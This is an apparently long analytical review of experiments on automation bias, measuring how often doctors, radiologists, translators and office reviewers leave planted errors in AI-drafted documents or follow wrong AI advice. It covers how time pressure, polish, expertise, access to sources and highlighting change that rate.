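Afterwards, 19 of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental effort, 15 thought they were safe to use and 14 thought they were accurate. These opinions have some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a doctor who overlooks an error has no reason to rate the draft lower, so satisfaction surveys of editors can't be used to detect the errors they leave in.

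#### What 20 more doctors could have shown

Every doctor saw the same drafts, so nobody answered the four difficult messages from scratch or with a correct draft. For those messages, editing produced more flawed replies than writing from scratch would have, unless at least 65% of unaided doctors would also have sent a flawed reply. A rate that high is hard to believe for the misspelt medicine or the textbook ketoacidosis, but easier to believe for the vaccine guidance.

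The other 14 drafts may have prevented mistakes, however. About 53 of the 360 replies contained a planted error. If the same doctors, writing unaided, had made errors in a fifth of their replies to the four difficult messages, they would have produced 16 flawed replies. The two methods would then produce the same number of flawed replies if the doctors also made errors in about 13% of their replies to the other messages, assuming that their edited versions of the sound drafts had no errors. Whether 13% is realistic depends on how strictly graders count omissions, which unaided doctors often make.

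Adding 20 doctors who had no drafts would have answered part of the question. If only five of them had missed the ketoacidosis, compared with 15 of those who had the draft, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Comparing results across all 18 messages would require far more doctors, because mistakes in routine replies are rarer.

An unassisted group would also have helped explain why doctors missed the errors. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound, but every doctor saw the same proportion of flawed drafts, so the experiment can't test this. Medical Economics mentions automation bias, burnout and *functional fixedness* (difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution). AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, lists similar reasons why clinicians overlook errors in AI output. But a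 busy doctor could also mistake a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without seeing a draft. If unaided doctors had missed it just as often, the draft would be an unlikely cause.

### Wrong diagnoses for doctors trained to check

The second experiment does have a group that received only correct advice. Qazi and colleagues ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They released it as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 doctors, all graduates of the 20-hour course on using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

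The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. Doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Each part earned points, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen.

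| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the harm of a single wrong recommendation, because the misled group also received sound advice on three cases. If its doctors did as well as the others on those three, the gap on the three flawed cases was twice the average gap. Their diagnostic reasoning scores on the flawed cases would then have averaged about 62%, or 23 points below the group with sound advice (28 after adjustment). The true gap could be smaller if spotting one error made doctors distrust the correct recommendations too.

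All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after such training. There was no untrained group, so the trial couldn't measure whether the course helped. Qazi and colleagues have since tested nudges intended to make doctors more careful.

#### Borrowing a baseline from another trial

Nobody worked without ChatGPT, so the experiment has no unassisted score, and a score from another study may not be a fair substitute. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial with a similar scoring system, in which 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources.

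The misled doctors in Pakistan scored 73.3%, close to the 74% for doctors with no AI, which at first sight suggests that advice that is wrong half the time is roughly as good as none. Scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 62% with flawed advice. Under the formula for the break-even share of flawed drafts, these figures imply that ChatGPT would lower scores only if it were wrong in more than about 47% of cases.

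But the 2024 trial could also support a much less favourable estimate. Access to the model raised scores in that trial by only two points. If sound advice also raised the Pakistani trial's scores by two points, the doctors there would have scored about 83% alone, and ChatGPT would do net harm once it was wrong in more than about 9% of cases. The two estimates differ fivefold, and neither trial shows which is closer to the truth. The 2024 trial involved different doctors and a different time limit, and it reported medians instead of means. A third group in the Pakistani trial, with about 22 doctors solving the same six cases without ChatGPT, would have provided a far better baseline than a figure borrowed from another trial.

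The 2024 trial also suggests that doctors sometimes trust a language model too little. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, so physicians who had access to it evidently failed to use much of what it could have given them. Doctors can follow wrong advice in one case and ignore good advice in the next, but an experiment that plants errors measures only how often they follow wrong advice.

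#### How far the result applies to documents

Like the cardiologists who used AMIE, the doctors in Pakistan wrote their own answers, so a wrong recommendation made an answer worse only if the doctor adopted it. People editing a draft might therefore leave in more errors than this trial suggests, especially if they are rushed. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, much longer than most would spend on a patient's message.

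Other differences point the opposite way. To reject a wrong diagnosis, a doctor has to work through the whole case again, while checking the length of a course of antibiotics against the prescription takes seconds. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may also lose further points in the scoring for the supporting findings and next steps, whereas a wrong number of days is usually a single error.

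The trial is therefore most relevant to documents that draw a conclusion from the evidence, such as a radiology report that names the likely disease or a reply that tells a patient whether to come in. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, for example, the flawed draft in effect gave a wrong diagnosis. The experiment with 18 messages is better evidence about wrong dates, doses and names, although only one of its four errors was of that kind.

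### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, the 14-point drop doesn't show automation bias in particular, because the same mistakes from a textbook or a respected colleague might have lowered scores just as much.

An experiment could test this by giving a third group the same flawed recommendations under a colleague's name.

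Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already run an experiment much like this one in *Do as AI say* (2021), which is probably the study of human and AI advice that Sánchez cites. They sent 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and diagnostic advice. Human experts produced all the advice, but about half the participants believed it came from an AI system and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, the advice was wrong on two randomly chosen cases.

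Under both labels, doctors were much less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists gave the right diagnosis both times, 28% gave the wrong one both times, and the rest were right once, for an overall accuracy of about 50%. The other doctors were right about 38% of the time. Both groups did about 40 percentage points better with correct advice.

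The label made no statistically significant difference to the diagnoses. That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. If the published regression coefficients follow the usual coding, doctors in both groups were somewhat more likely to reach the right diagnosis despite wrong advice when they thought a human had given it. Pooling the two groups puts the odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.4 times as high with the human label, with a rough 95% interval of 1.03 to 1.8. That would raise the share of correct diagnoses from, for example, 40% to 48%. Nobody planned this pooled comparison in advance, so it is weak evidence. Even if that estimate is accurate, the label would matter far less than whether the advice was right.

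Radiologists also rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they didn't follow it any less. So doctors' opinions of AI seem to be a poor guide to how they use it, whether they are suspicious like these radiologists or enthusiastic like the primary care doctors.

Other research conflicts on whether people trust advice more when it comes from a machine or from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies in which people relied more on algorithms than on human advisers, and one by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machines more heavily than human experts for the same rate of error. These findings could both hold if people trust a machine more at first but lose that trust faster once they catch it making a mistake. A planted error would then do most harm when it is the first in a series. Neither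 of the two experiments without an unassisted group can test this.

#### Advice compared with no advice

Telling some doctors that a colleague wrote the flawed draft would help to explain why editors miss errors, but it wouldn't show whether a clinic should use drafts. Even if doctors missed the ketoacidosis just as often when they thought a colleague had written the reply, a doctor writing without a draft might have sent the family to hospital instead of giving advice for a stomach virus. Measuring how often that would have happened requires an unassisted group.

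Gaube and colleagues left out an unassisted group on purpose. They argued that judging someone's advice is a different task from producing an answer, so the effect of the advice's source is clearer when everyone receives advice. That is sensible for their question, but it means the 40-point gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. Most of the gap is harm if the radiologists would have been right 85% of the time alone, but most of it is benefit if they would have been right only 55% of the time.

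Two of the X-rays had abnormalities in places where readers often overlook them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. The gap between correct and wrong advice was especially large on both. But many readers would presumably have missed these abnormalities without advice too, so the large gaps may mostly reflect how much the correct advice helped.

Experiments with an unaided baseline suggest that wrong advice is usually worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct ones made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably meaning ten times the odds). *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* mentions research on older cancer-detection software in which incorrect prompts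 made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. These results concern advice, so they don't show how many errors remain in an edited document, but they make it less likely that the doctors in Pakistan would have done just as badly on the flawed cases without ChatGPT.

Two of the three critics, Rodman and Zwaan, have since argued for a comparison with unaided people. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, their 2026 article in *BMJ Quality & Safety* proposes asking whether a clinician and an AI system together do better than human reasoning alone.

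### Notes that trainees edit

There is even less evidence on clinical notes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg wrote in *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) that no study had measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in notes drafted by AI scribes, or whether the notes they sign are accurate. Two of the three readers in the CT experiment by Acosta and colleagues were residents, but they were editing radiology reports, which a radiologist can check by looking at the scan again. Checking what a patient said is harder, because the trainee has to remember the conversation or find the passage in a recording.

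Raka and colleagues cite comparisons in which AI-drafted notes scored higher than physicians' own notes for thoroughness and organisation, but lower for accuracy and internal consistency. If a draft contains more false statements than a trainee would write, the trainee has to remove some of them to end up with as few as in a note written from scratch. Raka and colleagues also report that omissions are the most common error in these notes, so an experiment that planted only false statements would leave out the most common kind of error.

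In one proposed exercise, trainees see an actor playing a patient and then correct an AI note with planted errors. The errors would start out obvious and become subtler, and researchers would record how many of each type every trainee found and corrected. Trainees would also estimate how well they had checked the note and compare that estimate with their result. That comparison might teach them more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

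Raka and colleagues suggest a study comparing trainees who have taken a course in reviewing AI notes with trainees who haven't. Both groups would edit, so the study could show that the course works, but not that editing is safer than writing. They also want trainees to write some notes without AI to keep their skills. Researchers could use this exercise to add the missing unassisted group, with little extra work beyond the grading, if they used the same simulated consultations for writing and editing, chose at random who did which, and graded every note in full.

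## Which conditions make errors stay

Retention rates range across experiments from probably no more than 27% among the CT readers to 92% for one wrong detail in the video descriptions. These studies used different errors, drafts, editors and time limits, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed only one condition, ideally by assigning people to it at random. Few of these used drafts. Most gave people advice or asked them to review a text, so they show the direction of an effect in editing more reliably than its size.

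Time pressure seems to make people miss more errors when they edit, but it also seems to make them introduce more errors when they write unaided. So a condition that makes editors miss more errors doesn't always make editing the worse choice.

### Error type

An editor can spot a grammatical mistake just by reading the draft, but has to check a source to learn that a plausible sentence is false. *Towards acquiring post-editing abilities through research-informed practical tasks* (Pavlović and Antunović, 2021) comes closest to testing this difference. In the study, 44 translation students in Zagreb corrected a Croatian machine translation of a short medical summary. It had 41 natural errors, 17 of meaning and 24 of language, such as grammar or spelling. One group had the English original from the start, while the other worked from the Croatian alone for the first 22 minutes.

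| Errors found after 22 minutes | With the original | Without the original |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 62% | 50% |
| Language | 55% | 67% |
| All | 58% | 60% |

Without the original, students found far fewer errors of meaning than of language, but with it they found more. Which kind is harder to find therefore depends on what the editor has to compare the draft with. There were too few errors for firm conclusions, and the retention rates are probably too low, because the researchers compiled their list of errors from passages that at least one student had changed, which leaves out any error that everyone missed.

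People who have the source can still miss errors if they run the wrong check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI system that writes software. They missed defects that caused no visible failure, yet felt confident, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have exposed those defects. Rereading a draft for sense is also a generic check, and it won't reveal that "ten days" should be "seven".

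The evidence from text is mixed on whether editors miss omissions more often than false statements. Most people who edited the weak cooking draft never added the missing baking powder, but radiologists proofreading emergency reports found omissions about as often as other errors.

An experiment on breast screening compares the two kinds of error more directly, although it used images. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39%. In the 14 cases where it had marked healthy tissue, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can take a missing mark as reassurance, whereas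 a false mark at least makes them look at the spot.

Drafts don't offer that protection against false statements, because a false sentence looks like every other sentence, whereas the screening software drew attention to its false alarms. The experiment therefore supports the worry that editors will miss what a draft omits, but it gives little reason to expect that they will catch its false statements.

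### Fluency

A polished draft looks finished, and people may check finished work less critically. Atlassian, a workplace software company, tested this by having 903 office workers and other professionals each review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It described a self-help website without a plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests.

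The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions: unpolished, polished by AI, or polished with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Reviewers of the polished version without the label were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan than reviewers of the unpolished one, and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure of success. These are relative changes, so if half the reviewers of the unpolished version had noticed the missing plan, about 39% of those who saw the polished version without the label would have.

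Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so skimming doesn't explain the difference. These figures also imply that the polished version was somewhat longer. The AI's business language may have made the flaws harder to notice. Reviewers were also 2.5 times as likely to rate the polished proposal as highly finalized, and 18% less willing to give feedback. Some may have noticed a flaw but thought it was too late to mention it. An editor who can change the text directly has less reason to hold back, so the effect on editing could be smaller.

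According to Atlassian, the label removed nearly all of the effect. The share of people who considered the polished draft highly finalized fell from 37% to 21%, and people became as willing to criticise it as the unpolished version. Because the label came with a request for feedback, it's unclear from the experiment which of the two helped.

Atlassian ran and published this study itself, used a language model to classify the reviewers' comments, and tested only one proposal. The experiment with video descriptions suggests the opposite, since people who edited the weaker draft were less likely to add the missing ingredient. Making a draft rougher on purpose would therefore be a risky way to make editors more careful.

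### Expertise

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is the best-known evidence that experience protects people from wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups got 80% to 82% of ratings correct. When it was wrong, Sánchez reports, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

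The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America. Dratsch was surprised that even they followed so much bad advice. The study had no unaided baseline, so it isn't clear whether these readers did better on the misleading cases because they resisted the suggestions or because they would have been right more often anyway.

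#### Does experience make people resist bad advice?

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, included the missing baseline. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants first diagnosed each one unaided, then saw the same photographs again with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for three of them. These are the results for those three photographs:

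| Experience | Correct unaided | Correct with wrong suggestion | Points lost | Share of unaided accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced doctors were the most accurate, as in the mammogram experiment. But they had also been the most accurate without suggestions, and their accuracy fell by as many percentage points as the students' did. So the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment probably seemed more resistant to wrong suggestions partly because their unaided judgement was better. In the experiment on X-ray advice by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice also lowered accuracy by about as many percentage points for radiologists as for other doctors.

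Students lost half of their correct answers and doctors with more than five years' experience lost about a third, so experience looks more protective on this relative measure. Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions misled less experienced people more often. Both readings depend on only three photographs, which were harder than the rest, and only 34 people had 11 years' experience or more.

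The suggestions still helped every group overall, because 18 of the 21 were right. Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% among the most experienced doctors and from 61% to 73% among the least experienced.

#### Topic knowledge

Knowing the subject of the document may matter more than years of work. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half the estimates were wrong. Among residents in their first three years, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% when the estimate was right to 45.3% when it was wrong. Among fourth- and fifth-year residents, it barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

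These advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, despite having much less experience. The tasks probably explain this. The residents could compare the estimate with findings written out on the same page, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who knew how to interpret the findings could easily check the estimate. All the advanced residents had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of their extra years in radiology.

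A study of translation separates the two somewhat better, and it involved real editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had 16 specialists in natural language processing (software that handles human language) and four translators or linguists correct machine translations of scientific abstracts on that subject. They then counted every error in 24 drafts that both groups had edited.

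| | Subject specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Left untouched | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Introduced by the editor | 33 | 26 |
| Total in the final texts | 131 | 190 |

The translators knew more about editing, yet left almost twice as many errors untouched as the specialists did. They may not have recognised wrong technical terms, and translators also learn to change a machine translation only where necessary. Besides knowing the subject, the specialists knew exactly what the text was supposed to say, because the researchers had encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers. There were also only four translators, so one careless translator could account for much of the gap.

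The specialists' final texts had fewer wrong terms but more problems in how they conveyed the original, including omissions and overly literal passages. The specialists also introduced slightly more errors. Translation experience carries a similar risk. In *Investigating post-editing*, Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021) found that experienced translators tended to make unnecessary corrections to machine drafts, which can add mistakes.

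Atlassian also found that polish sharply reduced the number of flaws that entry-level employees noticed but had little effect on managers and people over 45. This fits the idea that experience protects reviewers, but the company didn't say how familiar these groups were with IT proposals. If the protection comes from subject knowledge, a clinic would do better to send a draft about an antibiotic to the junior doctor who prescribed it than to a senior colleague from another specialty. No experiment has tested such a choice directly.

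### Time pressure

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned time limits to people editing the same flawed AI draft. The closest randomized evidence comes from logic puzzles and from essays that people wrote with a chatbot.

#### Bad advice and countdown timers

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with countdown timers and some without. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

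People who saw the recommendation before answering repeated the AI's wrong or second-best choices 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them. The researchers suspect anchoring, because people in a hurry may stop adjusting away from the recommendation sooner. People who gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation repeated these choices 36% of the time without timers and 44% with them.

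Yet the timers hurt people without AI even more:

| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% |
| AI recommendation shown first | 77% | 74% |

Under time pressure, the advantage of having AI grew from 11 percentage points to 23, even though people followed more bad recommendations. In the break-even formula, time pressure raised both the retention rate and the number of errors people made unaided, and the second effect was larger. A less accurate AI system would make the result less favourable, because following it would cause more errors.

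Timers had a much weaker effect in the first experiment, where 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without them. People followed bad recommendations 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which probably made the two conditions more alike. If workers pick up the same habit, time pressure could affect how carefully they check drafts later in the day, even when they are no longer rushed.

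#### Essays from source documents

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task closer to professional writing. They asked 393 people to imagine they were city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted. Participants read seven documents, some of them unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them 10 or 30 minutes and one of four chatbot conditions: access throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

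The essay score counted valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of how trustworthy they were, and subtracted points for faults such as fabrications.

| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start scored higher than people without it when they had 10 minutes, but lower when they had 30. Neither gap is conclusive by itself, but the chatbot's effect clearly depended on the time limit. People without the chatbot used the extra 20 minutes to develop new arguments, while those who started with it added few arguments beyond the chatbot's.

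The chatbot made no errors in the researchers' tests, so this experiment doesn't measure whether errors stay in the final document. It is still relevant to writing from scratch, which benefits greatly from more time. The deadline could therefore determine whether editing or writing from scratch works better, as it may have in the legal trial with the 75-minute limit.

#### Mixed results among experts

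In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI estimates. They had a time limit for half the images. A wrong AI estimate overturned a correct first judgement about 7% of the time. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting mistakes larger. It also led the experts to give more weight to the AI's estimate, which they already weighted almost as heavily as their own.

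A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports that without time pressure, pathologists relied on the AI mainly when it agreed with what they already thought. Time pressure weakened this preference, though the researchers had expected the opposite, and the pathologists relied more on the AI overall. An editor in a hurry might likewise accept a sentence they would normally doubt.

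Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on automation under time pressure, perhaps because some saved time by ignoring its advice. Advice that appears beside the task is easy to ignore, but an editor can't ignore a draft without starting again. Time pressure therefore seems more likely to increase the number of errors editors leave in than to reduce it.

#### Editing against the clock

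The Zagreb students did edit a draft. They found 39% of the errors in the first ten minutes, which the researchers considered time pressure, and had found 60% after 12 more minutes. In those first ten minutes, 40% of the students missed even a glaring error, a medical "trial" translated as a court case, though nearly all of them found it in the end.

This comparison exaggerates what a longer deadline alone would achieve. The same students continued with the same text, so the number of errors found could only rise, and they also benefited from a break and a second reading. Students who knew from the start that they had 22 minutes might have read differently. Even after another 12 minutes, when everyone had finished, 30% of the errors remained untouched. About 12% of the attempted corrections also failed to fix the error fully, so close to 40% of the errors remained in some form.

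Some evidence also comes from ordinary professional work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. The examiners weren't editing AI drafts, but like editors, they can finish sooner by approving what is in front of them.

### Trust and the stated source

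People who trust a draft have less reason to check it. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the junior radiology residents followed many of the wrong estimates and gave them a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 1 from the advanced residents. But as with the primary care doctors, this doesn't establish that trust caused the mistakes, because people who miss an error have no reason to lower their rating.

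People who are confident in their own ability seem to rely less on AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more.

Some people are also more inclined than others to follow a machine's advice. In both experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, people who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half tended to do so again in the second. Personality questionnaires predicted this poorly. Planting a few errors in a draft would probably identify careless editors better than a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI.

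A draft's stated source appears to matter less than its content. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists thought less of X-ray advice when it was labelled as AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. This is the best evidence against the idea that distrust of AI makes people check carefully. However, the experiment tested advice, and the label could matter more when people have to decide whether to read a long draft at all.

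### Accountability

People might check more carefully if they expect to be held responsible for mistakes. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, suggests making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions and showing them how confident the AI is. The mammogram experiment didn't test either measure.

The closest evidence on accountability comes from the trivia questions with false premises, where putting money at stake reduced the share of missed errors only slightly. A patient's complaint is much more serious than losing a few cents, so real accountability might have a larger effect. But doctors are already responsible for the replies they send, so reminding them may add little. The consultants who followed GPT-4's wrong advice did so despite a professional incentive to do well.

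### Access to source documents

The Zagreb students found more errors of meaning when they had access to the source, but only once they had time to use it. For example, one English sentence was about how best to "disclose" a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The draft used a Croatian verb meaning "discover", which was fluent but changed the meaning.

| Students who missed the wrong verb | Original available from the start | Original available only after 22 minutes |
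|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 48% | 57% |
| After 22 minutes | 19% | 46% |
| At the end, after 34 minutes | 14% | 36% |

The original made little difference in the first ten minutes and a large difference after 22 minutes. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* reports a similar pattern among people answering clinical questions with a medical literature search tool. The tool raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points under high time pressure and by 29 under low time pressure. A clinic that attaches the patient's record to every draft but allows only a minute per reply may therefore gain very little.

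Receiving the source late also seems worse than having it from the start. The students who got it late had 12 minutes to compare their text with the original, yet more than a third still missed the wrong verb. In another sentence, the draft had turned a "study-based register" into a "study-based study". Of the students who got the source late, 21% left this error in their final text, compared with 5% of those who had it throughout. Some had noticed that something was wrong but didn't return to the passage once they could fix it. Each of these gaps is a difference of only a few students, and Pavlović and Antunović don't report assigning the groups at random.

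Students with the original found fewer language errors, so the total number found was about the same in both groups. Access to the source would still be worthwhile for a doctor's reply, since a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence. But sources don't guarantee a correct document, even when people have plenty of time. The consultants had the interview notes that contradicted GPT-4's recommendation, and many still adopted it.

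### Ranking the conditions

The table lists randomized comparisons first, then comparisons within a study that didn't assign the condition at random. Confidence refers to the effect on the retention rate when people edit documents. When a study tested a different task, this confidence is lower than confidence in the study's original result.

| Condition | Best study | Type of comparison | Effect | Confidence |
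|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles | Randomized | Bad advice followed 59% of the time, against 41% | Moderate that it raises retention, low on the size |
| Polished prose | Atlassian, reviewing a proposal | Randomized | Reviewers 22% and 15% less likely to notice two flaws | Low to moderate |
| AI or human label | Gaube and colleagues, X-ray advice | Randomized | No significant difference in diagnoses | Moderate that any effect is small |
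| Lack of topic knowledge | Minder and colleagues, editing translations | Within a study | 37% of errors left untouched, against 19% | Moderate on direction, low on the size |
| No access to the source | Pavlović and Antunović, editing a translation | Within a study | 50% of meaning errors found, against 62% | Moderate for errors of meaning, low for all errors |
| Less experience | Hedman and colleagues, eardrum photographs | Within a study | Wrong advice cost 15 to 20 points at every level | Low that experience itself protects |
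| Omission instead of false statement | Ten breast-screening readers, described by AuntMinnie | Within a study | Detection fell from 71% to 39% when AI missed a cancer, but false alarms did no such harm | Low |
| More trust in the AI | Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, written imaging reports | Within a study | Residents who followed more wrong estimates also trusted them more | Low, because cause and effect are unclear |
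| Less accountability | Trivia questions with and without money at stake | Within a study, indirect | 48% of false premises missed, against 40% | Low |

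## Experiments on helping editors catch errors

A clinic can change the software in which people edit, even if it can't make every editor an expert or remove every deadline. Two experiments suggest that such changes reduce errors. In one, researchers highlighted doubtful passages, and in the other, an editing program warned people about new information and helped them look it up. A third experiment, in which people wrote their own version before using AI, found benefits only in how they felt about their work.

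### Highlighting doubtful passages

Renée Richardson Gosline and colleagues at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on Accenture's researchers. They published the results in MIT Sloan Management Review as *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, which McLaughlin reprints in full in *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that 140 people took part.

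Each participant had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles. They received a text by ChatGPT and the prompt that had produced it, and could use as much or as little of the text as they liked. The researchers randomly gave them one of three versions:

- a draft with no highlighting
- a draft with possibly untrue statements in orange, and a list in blue of things that were in the prompt but missing from the draft
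- a draft with the same orange and blue marks, plus purple for text that matched the prompt, Accenture's databases or public sources

The highlighting tool was hypothetical, and algorithms and people together produced the highlights. The experiment therefore shows how editors respond to highlighting, but not how well software can produce it.

| | No highlighting | Orange and blue | Orange, blue and purple |
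|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlighting missed 31% more errors than people with it in the first summary and 10% more in the second. If these are relative differences, highlighting reduced the number of missed errors by about 24% and 9%. Gosline and colleagues don't report the share of errors that each group missed, so we can't calculate a retention rate.

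Highlighting helped much more with omissions, but people still missed about half of them even when shown a list of the missing items. Some may have decided that an item didn't belong in a short summary, in which case leaving it out wasn't a mistake. The list covered only items included in the prompt. A similar tool in a clinic wouldn't flag a reply that lacked a warning about a rash unless the prompt had specified one.

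The purple marks seem to have wasted time. They gave people more to look at, and people who had them detected no more omissions than those who didn't. The orange and blue marks may also have taken some time. The experiment could easily have failed to detect an increase of several minutes, because a typical group had fewer than 50 people and summaries normally took one to two hours without AI.

#### What happened to the unmarked errors?

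Gosline and colleagues deliberately left some planted errors unhighlighted. These errors are the most informative, because any real tool will miss some errors and editors may assume that unmarked text is correct. Readers of mammograms seem to have assumed this when software failed to mark a cancer. But the researchers don't report how many unmarked errors each group caught, or whether the figures of 31% and 10% include them, so we can't rule out that highlighting drew attention away from the unmarked errors.

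If highlighting makes editors miss more of the unmarked errors, that could cancel its benefit. Suppose editors leave in 50% of errors without highlighting, but with it they leave in 30% of the marked errors and 70% of the unmarked ones. A tool that marks 80% of the errors would lower the overall share left in to 38%, but one that marks only 40% would raise it to 54%.

#### Fewer errors, same attitudes

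Highlighting didn't significantly change how much people trusted AI tools or how willing they were to use them. All three groups were about equally likely to agree that they had become more aware of which errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Gosline's view that this suggests overconfidence. But the people with highlighting may have judged their own awareness correctly, because seeing one error marked in orange doesn't necessarily teach someone to find the next.

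The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, which Gosline and colleagues interpret as anchoring. This measure can't show whether the errors remained, because correcting "ten days" to "seven days" leaves a text almost identical.

Four of the seven authors worked for Accenture, whose innovation centre developed the tool.

### Warnings, searches and audits

Laban and colleagues built InkSync, an editing program in which GPT-4 suggests changes inside the text and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. It has three features for catching false statements:

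1. **Warn.** A label appears on any suggestion that adds new information.
2. **Verify.** The writer can click a button to get suggested web searches, then mark the suggestion as verified, incorrect or not sure.
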